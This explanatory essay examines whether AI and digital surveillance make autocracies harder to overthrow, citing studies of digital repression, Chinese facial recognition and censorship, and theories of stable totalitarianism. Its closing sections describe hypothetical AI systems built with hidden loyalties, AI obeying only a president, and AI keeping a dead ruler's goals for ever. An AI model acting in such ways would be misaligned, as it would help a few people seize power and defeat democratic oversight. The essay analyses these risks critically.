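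His historical comparison is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who retired to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. The comparison isn't exact, because Sejanus wanted power, while a program could do the same damage through an ordinary error or because the engineers who maintain it want their own candidate in power. Dictators have always had this problem with intelligence chiefs, and they usually respond by setting up several agencies that spy on one another. A ruler could do the same with several AI systems, but if the same company built them or they learned from the same data, they might all make the same mistakes.

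### Bremmer's J-curve

These arguments bear on an older claim that openness makes a state more stable. In 2006 the political scientist Ian Bremmer drew the relationship between a country's openness and its stability as a J-shaped curve. On his curve, closed autocracies are fairly stable, countries that have begun to open up are the least stable, and mature democracies are the most stable. The dip in the middle fits the finding that mixed regimes are the least durable.

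Bremmer now thinks technology is changing the shape of the J curve. In *Can democracy survive AI?*, the Oman Observer's reprint of his 2025 essay, he argues that the early internet spread information and power, whereas newer data-collection technologies concentrate both. As AI spreads, he expects both very closed and very open societies to become more fragile at first, which would flatten the J into a shallow U. Later, if a few governments or companies control the most advanced models, closed states could become more stable than open ones. He thinks this is avoidable, but only if decentralised open-source models prevail.

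The essay gives a mechanism but no measurements, and some of its history is doubtful. Bremmer links the reversal of the Arab Spring to the rise of closed systems in the age of data, but in Egypt the army removed an elected president in 2013 with soldiers and tanks, as it might have done in 1953. He also says little about why openness stabilised democracies. Part of the reason is that a government can learn from a secret ballot how many people want it gone, and voters can remove it without a revolution. AI might give an autocrat the same information, but it can't replace the peaceful means of removal, so a ruler who stays in power after learning that 70% of the public is hostile will still face that hostility.

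### What more data could solve

More data could solve much of the economic problem, at least in autocracies that keep their markets. Harvests, factory output and unpaid debts exist whether or not officials report them, and a ruler can measure many of them without relying on those officials. The ruler still has to want the truth and punish the people who hide it.

Data help less with Wintrobe's problem. They can expose a conspiracy that has already begun, which may prevent some coups. But they can't show what a general will do on the day the regime starts to lose, because the general may not have decided yet.

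Kuran's problem is the one that more data can't solve, because what each person will do depends on what they expect everyone else to do, and a single rumour can change those expectations overnight. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers in a country of 16 million people, and the regime still collapsed within a few months. A modern government would learn of the first protest much sooner than the Stasi did, so it might stop the second without having predicted either.

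## Have digital tools already made autocracies harder to overthrow?

Digital tools have probably made protests slightly less common in autocracies, but nobody has shown that the tools keep autocratic regimes in power for longer. Autocracies seem to fall less often than they did in the twentieth century, but that change comes from a drop in coups, which began before most governments had significant digital tools.

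### When the internet was going to end dictatorship

Many people once expected digital technology to make autocracies easier to overthrow. Reagan (1989) predicted in a speech at London's Guildhall that "the David of the microchip" would defeat the Goliath of totalitarianism (quoted in RealClearPolicy's *The Rise of the Internet & the New Age of Totalitarianism*, 2019). Communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months of the speech, but computers contributed little to their collapse because few of their citizens owned one.

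In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton (2000) made a similar case about China. He wanted Congress to normalise trade with China as the country joined the World Trade Organization, and argued that membership would make phones and internet access cheaper there. The number of Chinese internet addresses had already risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year. He compared the Chinese government's efforts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Ira Magaziner, who ran Clinton's internet policy, called censorship "effectively impossible", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

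Clinton also argued, less famously, that the Chinese state had been most people's employer, landlord and shopkeeper, so it would have fewer ways to control them as they moved to private firms. This argument was better than the joke because it identified a specific source of power that the party was giving up. But digital records have since restored some of that power. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, describes how Chinese agencies that share data can grant or deny particular people anything from a passport to a bus pass.

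In 2011 social media helped protesters remove long-ruling dictators in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. But within four years a former general was running Egypt, and Libya and Yemen were in civil war. Other autocrats learned from these uprisings: Russia's government flooded social media with favourable stories, and Iran's shut down the internet nationwide during the protests of November 2019.

### Ten years and 25 years

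Kendall-Taylor and colleagues argue that these methods have worked. They write that the typical dictatorship stayed in power for about ten years in the period from 1946 to 2000, and that this has since risen to nearly 25 years. Of the 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017 that lasted more than a year, the 54 that survived used more digital repression on average than the 37 that collapsed.

The jump from ten years to 25 is less impressive than it looks. Most of the 91 regimes were still in power, so the second figure must at least partly reflect how old they were at the time, not the length of completed reigns. The average age rises whenever few new regimes appear, even if the old ones are no stronger.

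Suppose there are 100 autocracies, each with a 5% chance of ending in any year, and that five new ones replace the five that end each year. Their average age settles at about 19 years. Now suppose new autocracies stop appearing.

| Years since the last new autocracy | Autocracies left | Average age | Annual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 19 years | 5% |
| 10 | 60 | 29 years | 5% |
| 20 | 36 | 39 years | 5% |

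The average age doubles in twenty years, although no regime has become any harder to overthrow.

Something like this has happened in the real world. *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, a 2020 working paper by the same three political scientists (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright), charts the regimes in its data. Only 18 of them began after 2000, about one a year. At least 198 must have begun in the previous 55 years, since 198 fell in that period and there were more autocracies at the end of it than at the start. Many of those were in newly independent countries, so they were bound to be young. For example, a regime in a country that became independent in 1960 could be no more than ten years old in 1970.

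The annual failure rate is a fairer test, and we can estimate it from the published figures. Frantz and colleagues count 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, or 3.8% a year, which implies about 1,080 years of autocratic rule summed across countries. Their count excludes regimes that foreign armies overthrew, and including all 44 endings raises the rate to 4.1%. For 1946 to 2000, the dataset by Geddes and colleagues, which the newer figures extend, has 198 endings in roughly 3,950 years, or 5% a year.

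If a constant 5% of regimes fell each year, the average regime would last 20 years, and at 4.1% it would last about 25. The 25-year figure is therefore about right on this measure, but the earlier figure should be 20 years, not ten. Even this smaller increase may be luck. At the old rate, 54 regimes would have fallen after 2000 instead of 44, and such a count typically varies by about seven by chance.

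### Coups became rare, but protests did not

The causes of these endings are more informative than the total. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues report that coups caused about a third of the 198 earlier endings and protests about 16%. Of the 44 later endings, coups caused about 9% and protests 23%, while 19 regimes lost power through elections. They conclude that mass protest has become the main threat to dictators. The table shows rough annual risks calculated from their shares.

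| Cause | 1946–2000 | Annual risk | 2001–2017 | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup | about 66 | 1.7% | 4 | 0.4% |
| Protest | about 32 | 0.8% | 10 | 0.9% |
| Everything else, including elections | about 100 | 2.5% | 30 | 2.8% |
| All endings | 198 | 5.0% | 44 | 4.1% |

Protest now causes a larger share of autocratic collapses because coups cause so few. An autocracy's yearly risk of being toppled by protesters has barely changed. If we ignore coups, autocracies fell slightly more often after 2000 than before.

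Anyone who credits digital tools with the improvement therefore has to argue that they prevented coups. This is possible, since surveillance can expose plotters, but both changes began too early for digital tools to explain them. Djuve and colleagues date the decline in coups to about 1981 and the lull in regime breakdowns to 1995, when less than 1% of the world's population was online.

But the risk could have stayed steady because two large effects cancelled out. The internet also makes protests easier to organise, so the number of successful ones might have risen sharply if governments had not fought back online. (Many of the 19 elections followed protest campaigns too, so the table may understate what protesters achieved.) To find out whether the effects cancelled out, we have to compare autocracies that use more digital repression with those that use less.

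### What the authors' own tests found

Frantz and colleagues made that comparison. They built an index of digital repression from six of V-Dem's expert ratings, which cover how much each government filters or shuts down the internet and monitors, censors, blocks or replaces social media. They then checked whether a regime faced fewer protests in the year after its score rose.

The researchers compared each regime with its own past and adjusted for population, the leader's time in office, the government's technical capacity and how much domestic online media people consume.

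A one-unit rise in the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the yearly chance of a protest of at least 50 people by four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so an average regime that tightened its controls by that much would still face a protest in more than half of all years. A second measure, which also reflects the number of protests, fell by 6% to 10%.

The main example is Cambodia, which had 36 anti-government protests in 2014 and one in 2017. In between, the government set up a cyber unit to monitor the internet and gave itself wide powers over telecoms companies. But it also used brute force against protesters, and in November 2017 a court dissolved the main opposition party, so it is hard to say how much of the decline in protests came from online controls.

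Frantz and colleagues also found that torture and political killings rose when digital repression did. They suggest that police use surveillance to identify whom to arrest. In Egypt, a hacking campaign against dissidents' phones led to the arrest of at least 33 opposition figures. If this pattern is general, digital repression doesn't replace the older, more violent kind.

The results for survival are much weaker. When Frantz and colleagues compared different regimes, an extra unit of digital repression was associated with an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. That would be a large effect, since the average risk was 3.7% and a regime at 2.4% would last an average of 42 years instead of 27. But the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods.

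It also compares very different countries. North Korea has the highest score in the data, and its regime had already lasted 52 years by 2000. When the researchers looked instead at what happened after a regime increased its own digital repression, the effect on its survival was close to zero.

The *Foreign Affairs* article described digital autocracies as "far more durable" than their predecessors and less technologically savvy peers. The working paper, which appeared a month later and reached a much smaller audience, describes the link with durability as "relatively small and statistically insignificant".

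Still, the weak result doesn't prove that digital repression has no effect. With only 41 collapses, the study could easily have missed an effect that extends the life of the average regime by half. Suppose half of the 1,080 years of autocratic rule carried a 3.7% annual risk of collapse and the other half a 2.4% risk. We would expect about 20 collapses in the higher-risk half and 13 in the other, but chance typically moves that gap of seven by about six.

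Events since 2017 provide a rough test on new cases. The working paper ranks about 50 regimes still in power at the end of that year by their average digital repression. At least seven have since fallen, four from the less repressive half (Armenia, Botswana, Malaysia and Gabon) and three from the more repressive half (Syria, Bangladesh and Sudan). Tunisia's old regime scored higher than any of these seven, and higher than China, but it was the first to fall in the Arab Spring.

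Seven cases are too few to settle the question, and it is debatable whether to count others, such as Ethiopia and Thailand. A proper test would need to code recent regime endings consistently. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2026) already provides the repression data for 2004 to 2024.

### Facial recognition and the weather

Studies of one tool in one country can measure its effects more closely. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 incidents of unrest in China with almost three million government contracts, which show when local police bought facial recognition software. One 2018 contract from Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

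Police bought more facial recognition software in the three months after unrest. Its effect is therefore hard to measure, because the places with the most software also tend to have the most unrest, and a simple comparison might suggest that the software causes protests.

To get around this problem, the researchers used local weather records to predict when unrest was most likely, since weather affects whether people protest and isn't affected by police purchases. They then checked whether weather that favored unrest produced less of it where the police already had more software.

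When police had bought one standard deviation more facial recognition software, the effect of protest-friendly weather was about a quarter smaller. It was at least half smaller where police had also bought surveillance cameras, although cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools, banks and similar bodies made no clear difference either, which is evidence that the result doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

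But the reduction of a quarter applies only to the weather's effect on unrest. In average weather, the same increase in software lowers unrest by only about 6%, and with all the controls included, the estimate drops below 2% and could easily be zero. About a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Few incidents of any kind endanger a national government.

MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* reports the researchers' caveat that they cannot directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. They also do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI.

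They also found that within two years of winning a police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. This finding matters more for the future because, even if facial recognition did little for the party up to 2020, the party's purchases were helping to pay for better versions, which other governments can buy.

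### Arrests instead of public services

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that digital surveillance reduces a ruler's need to keep everybody content, because it helps identify dangerous opponents. If only ten people in a county of 100,000 might organise an uprising and the police don't know who they are, the government can try to calm them by improving services for all 100,000. If surveillance gives the police the ten names, arresting those people costs less than improving services for everyone.

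Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that installed surveillance systems at different times. Suppose, for example, that arrests of activists rise from 10 to 16 in counties with a new system and from 10 to 12 in counties without one. The estimated effect of the system is then four extra arrests. According to a summary by PoliSciData, Xu found that surveillance led to more targeted arrests and fewer public goods.

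The method assumes that arrests would have followed the same path in both groups without the new systems. There is reason to doubt this, given the evidence that police buy facial recognition after unrest. A county that expects trouble may install surveillance and also arrest more activists than it would have otherwise, even if the surveillance has no effect. The fall in public goods is harder to explain this way, because a local government worried about unrest would normally have a reason to spend more on them.

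If Xu is right, surveillance saves the ruler money but leaves the public worse off, so it could either help or hurt the regime's chances of survival. People may not resent the surveillance itself very much. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu 2023) found, in a survey experiment with students in two regions of China, that digital surveillance damaged trust between people less than surveillance by human agents did. But *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (Chen and Zhan) argues that the effect of digital surveillance on everyday obedience fades as people get used to it and learn what they can get away with.

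### Censorship that few people try to escape

The best experiment on censorship suggests that it can work even when people have a way around it. In a 2019 study, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software for bypassing China's internet filters and followed them for 18 months. Access alone changed very little. Many students never activated the software, and hardly any of those who did used it to read foreign news.

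The researchers then offered some students small rewards for learning what foreign news sites were reporting. Those students kept reading the sites after the rewards stopped, and came to trust their government less. They told their roommates some of what they learned, but not enough for the news to spread far.

Clinton had assumed that people would want to see whatever the government was hiding. If most of them don't look for it, an AI system that catches the last few forbidden posts adds little in normal times. The danger for the government is that people may suddenly become curious, as they did in the experiment when offered a small reward. A financial crash or an epidemic would give them a stronger reason to look, and that is when a more capable censor would be most useful to the government.

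Governments without China's technical skills can now buy similar tools. Leaked files that researchers and journalists published in September 2025 showed that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, had supplied filtering and monitoring systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. But internet filters cannot stop armed rebels, who had taken large parts of Myanmar from its junta.

### Pei's millions of informants

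The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Chinese Communist Party's control rests mainly on organised people, and less on technology. The book draws on police gazettes, local yearbooks and leaked documents. A fairly small secret police directs millions of informants, perhaps around 1% of the population, and party members keep watch in universities, villages, delivery companies and Tibetan monasteries. Much of this system is older than facial recognition, and parts of it go back to Mao.

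Kendall-Taylor and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that most dictatorships could never build anything like East Germany's Stasi, but that a ruler can now buy the technology and train a small group of officials to use it.

The evidence is mixed on whether software replaces people. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests that software replaces some police work, but the figures cover only official police jobs, not the informants Pei considers most important. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, describe a merger of digital technology with grassroots organisations, which suggests that the party doesn't see software as a replacement for people.

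Comparisons between countries also fit Pei's view fairly well, because they show that having the tools isn't enough. Daminov, a researcher at Central European University, compared 83 non-democratic regimes and found that some technologically advanced ones seldom use covert repression, while some with much less technology use it far more.

Pei is probably right about the past. China's regime survived for decades after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and for most of that time it had little or no facial recognition. This matters for forecasts about other countries, because a dictator who imports Chinese cameras still lacks an organization like the Chinese Communist Party, which has about 100 million members. Pei's evidence is less useful for predicting what will happen once software can do more of the informants' work.

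### Shutdowns, and protests that won anyway

When censorship and surveillance fail, a government can still turn off the internet. The digital rights advocacy group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. A shutdown stops protesters from coordinating online, but it makes it obvious to everyone that something serious is happening. Shutdowns also become more expensive as more of the economy moves online. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* argues more broadly that authoritarian governments' growing dependence on information technology will become a weakness.

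In September 2025, Nepal's elected government blocked 26 social media platforms. Huge protests against the ban and corruption followed, and the prime minister resigned within a week. This shows that blocking social media can bring people onto the streets, but because Nepal was a democracy, it doesn't show that an autocracy would have fallen. In Madagascar a few weeks later, young people who had organised online protested over water and power cuts until an army unit joined them and the president fled. A colonel then took power, so the protests did not lead to democracy.

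Bangladesh is a better test, because its government was among the more digitally repressive in Frantz and colleagues' data. When students protested in July 2024 against job quotas, the government cut off the internet across the country for days, and its forces killed hundreds of people. The protests grew anyway. On 5 August, after the army declined to shoot at crowds to enforce a curfew, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled to India.

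Iran's rulers also cut off the internet during the protests of January 2026, but their forces were willing to keep shooting, and the regime survived.

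## Could machines free rulers from needing soldiers, workers and heirs?

Machines could eventually free rulers from needing most soldiers and workers, but heirs would be harder to replace. By late 2026, no ruler was close to doing without any of the three. If that becomes possible, it will weaken several of the causes that have ended past dictatorships and make democracies easier to overthrow.

Neither Sheikh Hasina nor Iran's rulers could be sure whether their forces would shoot at protesters. A ruler with autonomous weapons would have much less reason to worry about soldiers refusing to fire.

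### The people a ruler depends on

Almost every dictator needs other people's cooperation. In lecture notes on dictatorship, the economist Bryan Caplan acknowledges that a few rulers, such as Stalin, came close to deciding everything alone. The rest have had to share power in practice with people who might stage a coup if ignored. Svolik counted 303 autocratic leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as ministers and officers removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

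Insiders matter in uprisings too, because someone has to order the shooting and others have to obey. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party imprisoned him and sent other units, which killed hundreds of people or more. That October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces deployed there let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A regime can survive one general's refusal if others will obey, but not if most refuse at once.

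Rulers have long tried to reduce this risk by recruiting guards from a loyal tribe or sect, or by bringing in foreigners with no relatives in the crowd, as Iran did with its foreign militias in January 2026. Armed robots would reduce the risk much further.

Workers can also bring down a government by refusing to work. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of the Shah's export income while his army was still largely intact. In Poland two years later, strikes forced a communist government to recognise an independent trade union, Solidarity, which won the partly free election of 1989.

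### When the leader dies

A dictator who names an heir gives that person a reason to seize power early, but naming no one leaves rivals to fight over the succession. After Stalin died in 1953, his police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, looked likely to dominate his successors until Marshal Zhukov and a group of officers arrested him at a meeting. Four years later, most of the party's top committee tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev, but military aircraft flew his supporters to Moscow for a larger meeting, which saved him. After Mao's death in 1976, the leadership's own guards arrested his widow and her allies within a month. The scholar Joseph Torigian, whose book on these struggles is the subject of Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), argues that personal prestige, compromising information and control of armed men decided them more than votes or policies did.

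But all these regimes survived their leader's death, as most do. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that the regime survived in 92% of the 79 cases they studied in which a dictator died in office between 1946 and 2014. Violent deaths may be more disruptive. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful assassinations with attempts that failed, often by luck, and found that killing an autocrat made a move to democracy about 13 percentage points more likely.

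An 8% risk at each succession is small over the next decade, but it compounds. If the risk stayed constant, a regime would have a 43% chance of getting through ten successions and less than a 2% chance of getting through fifty, which would take a thousand years at twenty years per leader.

Monarchies partly solved the problem of succession long before computers. The political scientists Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that monarchs were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. Everyone knew who came next, and the heir was usually young enough to wait. Democracies have a better solution, since a defeated party can try again in a few years. A reader commenting on Caplan's article for Econlib (2005) made this point, calling succession one of democracy's great virtues.

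### Why the rich gave everyone else the vote

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain democracy by rulers' dependence on other people. They start by asking why an elite would ever give up power. Suppose that the rich receive a share *θ* of national income, and that a revolution would destroy a share *μ* of that income and leave the rest to the poor. The poor have 1 − *θ* now and would have 1 − *μ* afterwards, so they gain from a revolution whenever *θ* is greater than *μ*.

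The rich could try to buy off the poor, but the poor may refuse because they can foresee that the rich will be able to stop paying once the threat of revolution has passed. That threat is usually brief, such as during a slump or after a lost war. Giving the poor the vote is a more believable promise, because voters can go on taxing the rich afterward. The rich could instead use repression, and they will choose whichever option leaves them better off.

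Garfinkel, who doubts for other reasons that democracy's two-century rise will last, uses this theory to explain why industrialisation helped democracy. Like von Knebel, he cites mass armies, the need for educated workers and wealth that owners can move abroad. He adds that a car factory is harder to divide among the poor than land is. He also argues that repression became harder because crowds gather quickly in cities and a stoppage in one industry can halt several others.

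He then asks what would happen if machines did nearly all work more cheaply than people. Strikes and refusals to serve in the army would no longer hurt anyone in power, and automated police could handle protests. Most people would live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments. Voters might therefore demand far more redistribution, especially since the rich could no longer say they had worked for their money and taxing them would disrupt production less. The elite would also gain nothing from paying for schools.

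The table puts invented numbers on the argument, for a country with a national income of 100.

| | Industrial country | Fully automated country |
|---|---|---|
| Income of the rich before tax | 50 | 95 |
| Cost to the rich of democracy | 20 | 45 |
| Cost to the rich of repression | 25 | 5 |
| Cheaper choice for the rich | Democracy | Repression |

Either change alone would make repression cheaper than democracy. Repression at 5 would cost less than democracy did under the old taxes, and democracy at 45 would cost more than repression used to.

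Automation might also make the country much richer. If national income grew tenfold, the rich could give everyone else as much as they used to earn for only 5% of the new total, and many would probably do so to avoid trouble. Von Knebel compares this to the Gulf monarchies, which provide services in return for obedience, and thinks such autocracies could be the most stable kind because people would like them. But the people receiving the money could not make the rich keep paying. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, this same problem led elites to grant the vote.

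### How well the theory fits

Britain in 1832 fits the theory quite well. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places closer to the farm workers' riots of 1830 were more likely to elect politicians who favoured extending the vote. That is better evidence than Earl Grey's remarks about preventing revolution, since he might have made them just to frighten opponents.

Many other cases fit badly. The political scientists Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman examined the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between rich and poor in only just over half of them. A substantial number of the transitions took place in very unequal countries, where the rich should have resisted hardest. Conflict of this kind drove less than a third of the returns to autocracy. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without threatening a revolution, and India adopted universal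 suffrage when most of its people were poor farmers.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels offer nearly the opposite theory. They argue that the people who push for democracy are often newly rich groups who lack political power and fear that the ruler will take their property. If this is right, the owners of AI companies might come to defend parliaments and courts, at least in countries where they don't control the government.

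Even a perfect account of how democracies begin would not show that they end when the conditions that produced them disappear. Pensioners can't strike or fight, but they do well in most democracies because they vote, which shows that institutions can protect people who have no economic leverage. Pensioners would be in a weaker position if the army and police were machines that answered only to their owner. Garfinkel himself advises against trusting any of these theories too much. His argument is a good reason to worry about full automation, but a much weaker basis for predicting how many democracies would fail.

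### What oil states suggest

Countries with a lot of oil are the nearest thing to a test, since their governments can fund themselves from oil instead of taxes on workers. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI systems, argues that governments living off taxes on AI would similarly lose their reason to look after citizens. It cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. These two monarchies instead suggest that a government with its own income can keep people fairly comfortable without letting them vote.

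*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) points to Norway as a counterexample, because the country puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most of its people. But Norway was already a rich, long-established democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958 and still lost it about forty years later. So a resource that makes workers less necessary does not have to destroy an existing democracy, though it probably makes a new one less likely to appear.

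Economists often measure workers' importance by labour's share of national income, but pay can rise even as this share falls. Average pay is labour's share multiplied by output per worker. If automation cuts the share from 60% to 50% while raising output per worker from 100 to 140, pay rises from 60 to 70. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it studied, a technology that reduced labour's share would raise wages. However, higher pay doesn't necessarily give workers political leverage, which depends on how much rulers would lose if people stopped working. The estimate also comes from economies that still employ nearly everyone, so we can't use it to predict what would happen in one that employed almost no one.

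By late 2026, automation was nowhere near replacing the workers and soldiers rulers depend on. AI systems could do much office work, including a lot of programming, and according to *What is Work For?* (2026), early evidence suggests that they affect both routine and non-routine mental work. But most workers still had jobs, and even the armies that used the most drones needed many people to operate, supply and repair the drones.

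### Caplan's case for stable totalitarianism

A totalitarian government tries to remake the way people live and think, so it controls far more than an ordinary dictatorship. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Caplan asked whether such a government could last for ever. He argues that the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived largely by accident. Only defeat in war removed Hitler. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved.

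Caplan thinks the weakness was succession. Khrushchev kept the Soviet system but released most of its slave labourers. Later leaders stopped public discussion of Stalin's crimes, but by 1985 they were short of reliable veterans from his time and chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. In China, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private households. Caplan thinks the old policies could have continued, but the new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for them.

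Caplan argues that senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by closing its borders, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and falls so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. A world government would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate without the risk of being removed by them. Caplan therefore most fears technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards a single world state.

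North Korea fits this theory poorly. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland and knew how people lived elsewhere, yet he kept the system he inherited. His country has fallen far behind South Korea, but its nuclear weapons make it very risky to attack. The Chinese case is also less clear than Caplan suggests. He writes that Mao could have made continuity more likely by killing people like Deng, but Torigian argues that Hua Guofeng, Mao's successor, whom Deng pushed aside, differed from Deng on policy much less than is usually thought. If Torigian is right, China might have changed course without Deng.

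Caplan thought the main danger to totalitarian regimes came from secret sceptics inside the party. Cameras would not expose them, so he did not expect better surveillance to help these regimes last longer. He worried more about brain scans that could detect doubt, drugs that made people docile, and genetic tests that kept independent thinkers out of power. These would all make human officials more reliable. Since 2008, replacing those officials with machines has come to look more realistic.

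### An heir that does not change its mind

The fullest recent version of the argument is *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which the researcher Stephen Clare wrote for the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2024. It identifies foreign enemies, internal resistance and succession as the forces that have ended totalitarian regimes, and suggests how advanced AI might overcome each. A country with much better AI than its rivals might defeat them or frighten them into submission, then watch them for signs of catching up. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could suppress resistance at home.

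A dictator might try to postpone succession by living longer. Kim Il-Sung had transfusions of young people's blood, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. Clare takes more seriously the possibility that a dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and police and order it to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death.

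*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether that could work. It assumes that developers can build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can, and make it follow the goals they intend. A computer can store a detailed record of someone's values and consult it whenever a new question comes up, whereas people forget or reinterpret their predecessors' wishes.

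Copying protects the record from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. A single copy would probably not last a century. With nine copies in different places that compare themselves every year, the record would be lost only if a majority were corrupted in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 80 million if the errors are independent.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it is technically feasible for AI-run institutions to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if nobody outside were strong enough to stop them. They do not claim that this is likely. Their work filled a gap that the writer Holden Karnofsky had pointed out in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, where he called his own discussion of such permanent societies "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report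 supported it.

A ruler could still fail in several ways. Backup copies don't help if the original instructions were wrong, since all nine would preserve the same mistake. They also do little against a flaw that every copy shares, such as a security hole that lets a rebel change all of them at once. Foreign rivals with nuclear weapons could make conquest too dangerous to attempt.

A dictator would also face threats from insiders. The engineers who build and maintain the system could become as dangerous as generals are now. The dictator's children and ministers may not want a machine to govern them forever on a dead person's instructions, so they would have reason to change it while they still could. To stop them, the dictator would have to give the machine control of the army while still alive, which would mean trusting it completely.

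### How likely is it?

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He repeated the figure in a post for Econlib (2008). His chapter shows how the estimate would change under different conditions.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
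| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| No fall in the number of independent countries | 0.1% |
| Only one country left | 25% |

Almost all the risk therefore comes from the world having fewer governments. To be consistent with these figures, Caplan must also put the probability of a single world state at 20% or less, because a higher probability would alone contribute more than 20% × 25% = 5% to the risk.

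Clare estimated the risk over roughly the next century at about 0.3% by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries to use it that way, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The last figure is low mainly because Clare expects other countries to resist and thinks a would-be eternal dictator would have to anticipate too many future changes. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, Clare describes the risk as "much less than 1%" and mentions that others have put it as high as 5%.

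The two estimates are closer than that comparison suggests, because they cover different periods. A 5% risk spread evenly over a thousand years is about 0.5% a century. The estimates also describe somewhat different events, since Clare's includes permanent totalitarian rule over one large country and Caplan's does not.

Neither estimate rests on data, and Clare's first two numbers now look low. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, and if many governments had a tool that could keep them in power forever, it would be surprising if none tried to use it. Raising those two numbers to 75% and 90% gives a combined probability of 3.4%. That result depends mostly on the 5% chance of success, which is hard to estimate from history because nobody has ever had such a tool.

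### Coups in democracies

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use the same technology to seize power in a democracy. Davidson discusses the paper in an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

An ordinary coup needs many people to cooperate. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers want above all to end up on the winning side, so plotters seize the television station to convince everyone that they have already won. Each extra conspirator also makes the plot more likely to be exposed. If every member has a 5% chance of giving it away, a plot of twenty people has a 36% chance of staying secret, compared with 86% for a plot of three.

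Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make so many helpers unnecessary. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the president. An executive or engineer could build a hidden loyalty into a system, and the army could buy the system without noticing. Or the head of an AI company could have sole access to a model far better than any other at planning, hacking and designing weapons. These dangers depend on much more capable systems than those of 2025, but they could arise even in a rich country with a long-established democracy.

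Treisman's estimate that American democracy had a 0.04% chance of failing in a year is based on a period when overthrowing an elected government took the cooperation of thousands of people. If machines remove that requirement, the record of rich democracies will no longer describe the risk they face. The first opportunity for a coup without that cooperation may well arise in a democracy, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power.

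Automation could also damage democracies through elections, because benefits may not keep displaced workers content. *What is Work For?* cites research showing that welfare payments have not stopped workers who lost out to technology from drifting towards populist parties. It suggests that work gives people much more than wages, including status and, in some jobs, a sense of purpose, which a government would find hard to replace.

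### Will the machines obey?

All these scenarios assume that the machines do what their owners want, but developers' methods for ensuring this are still imperfect. Copies of the same program will probably all respond to an order to fire in the same way, whereas some human soldiers will refuse and others won't. If a ruler depended on one system, a fault that stopped one machine could therefore stop the whole army.

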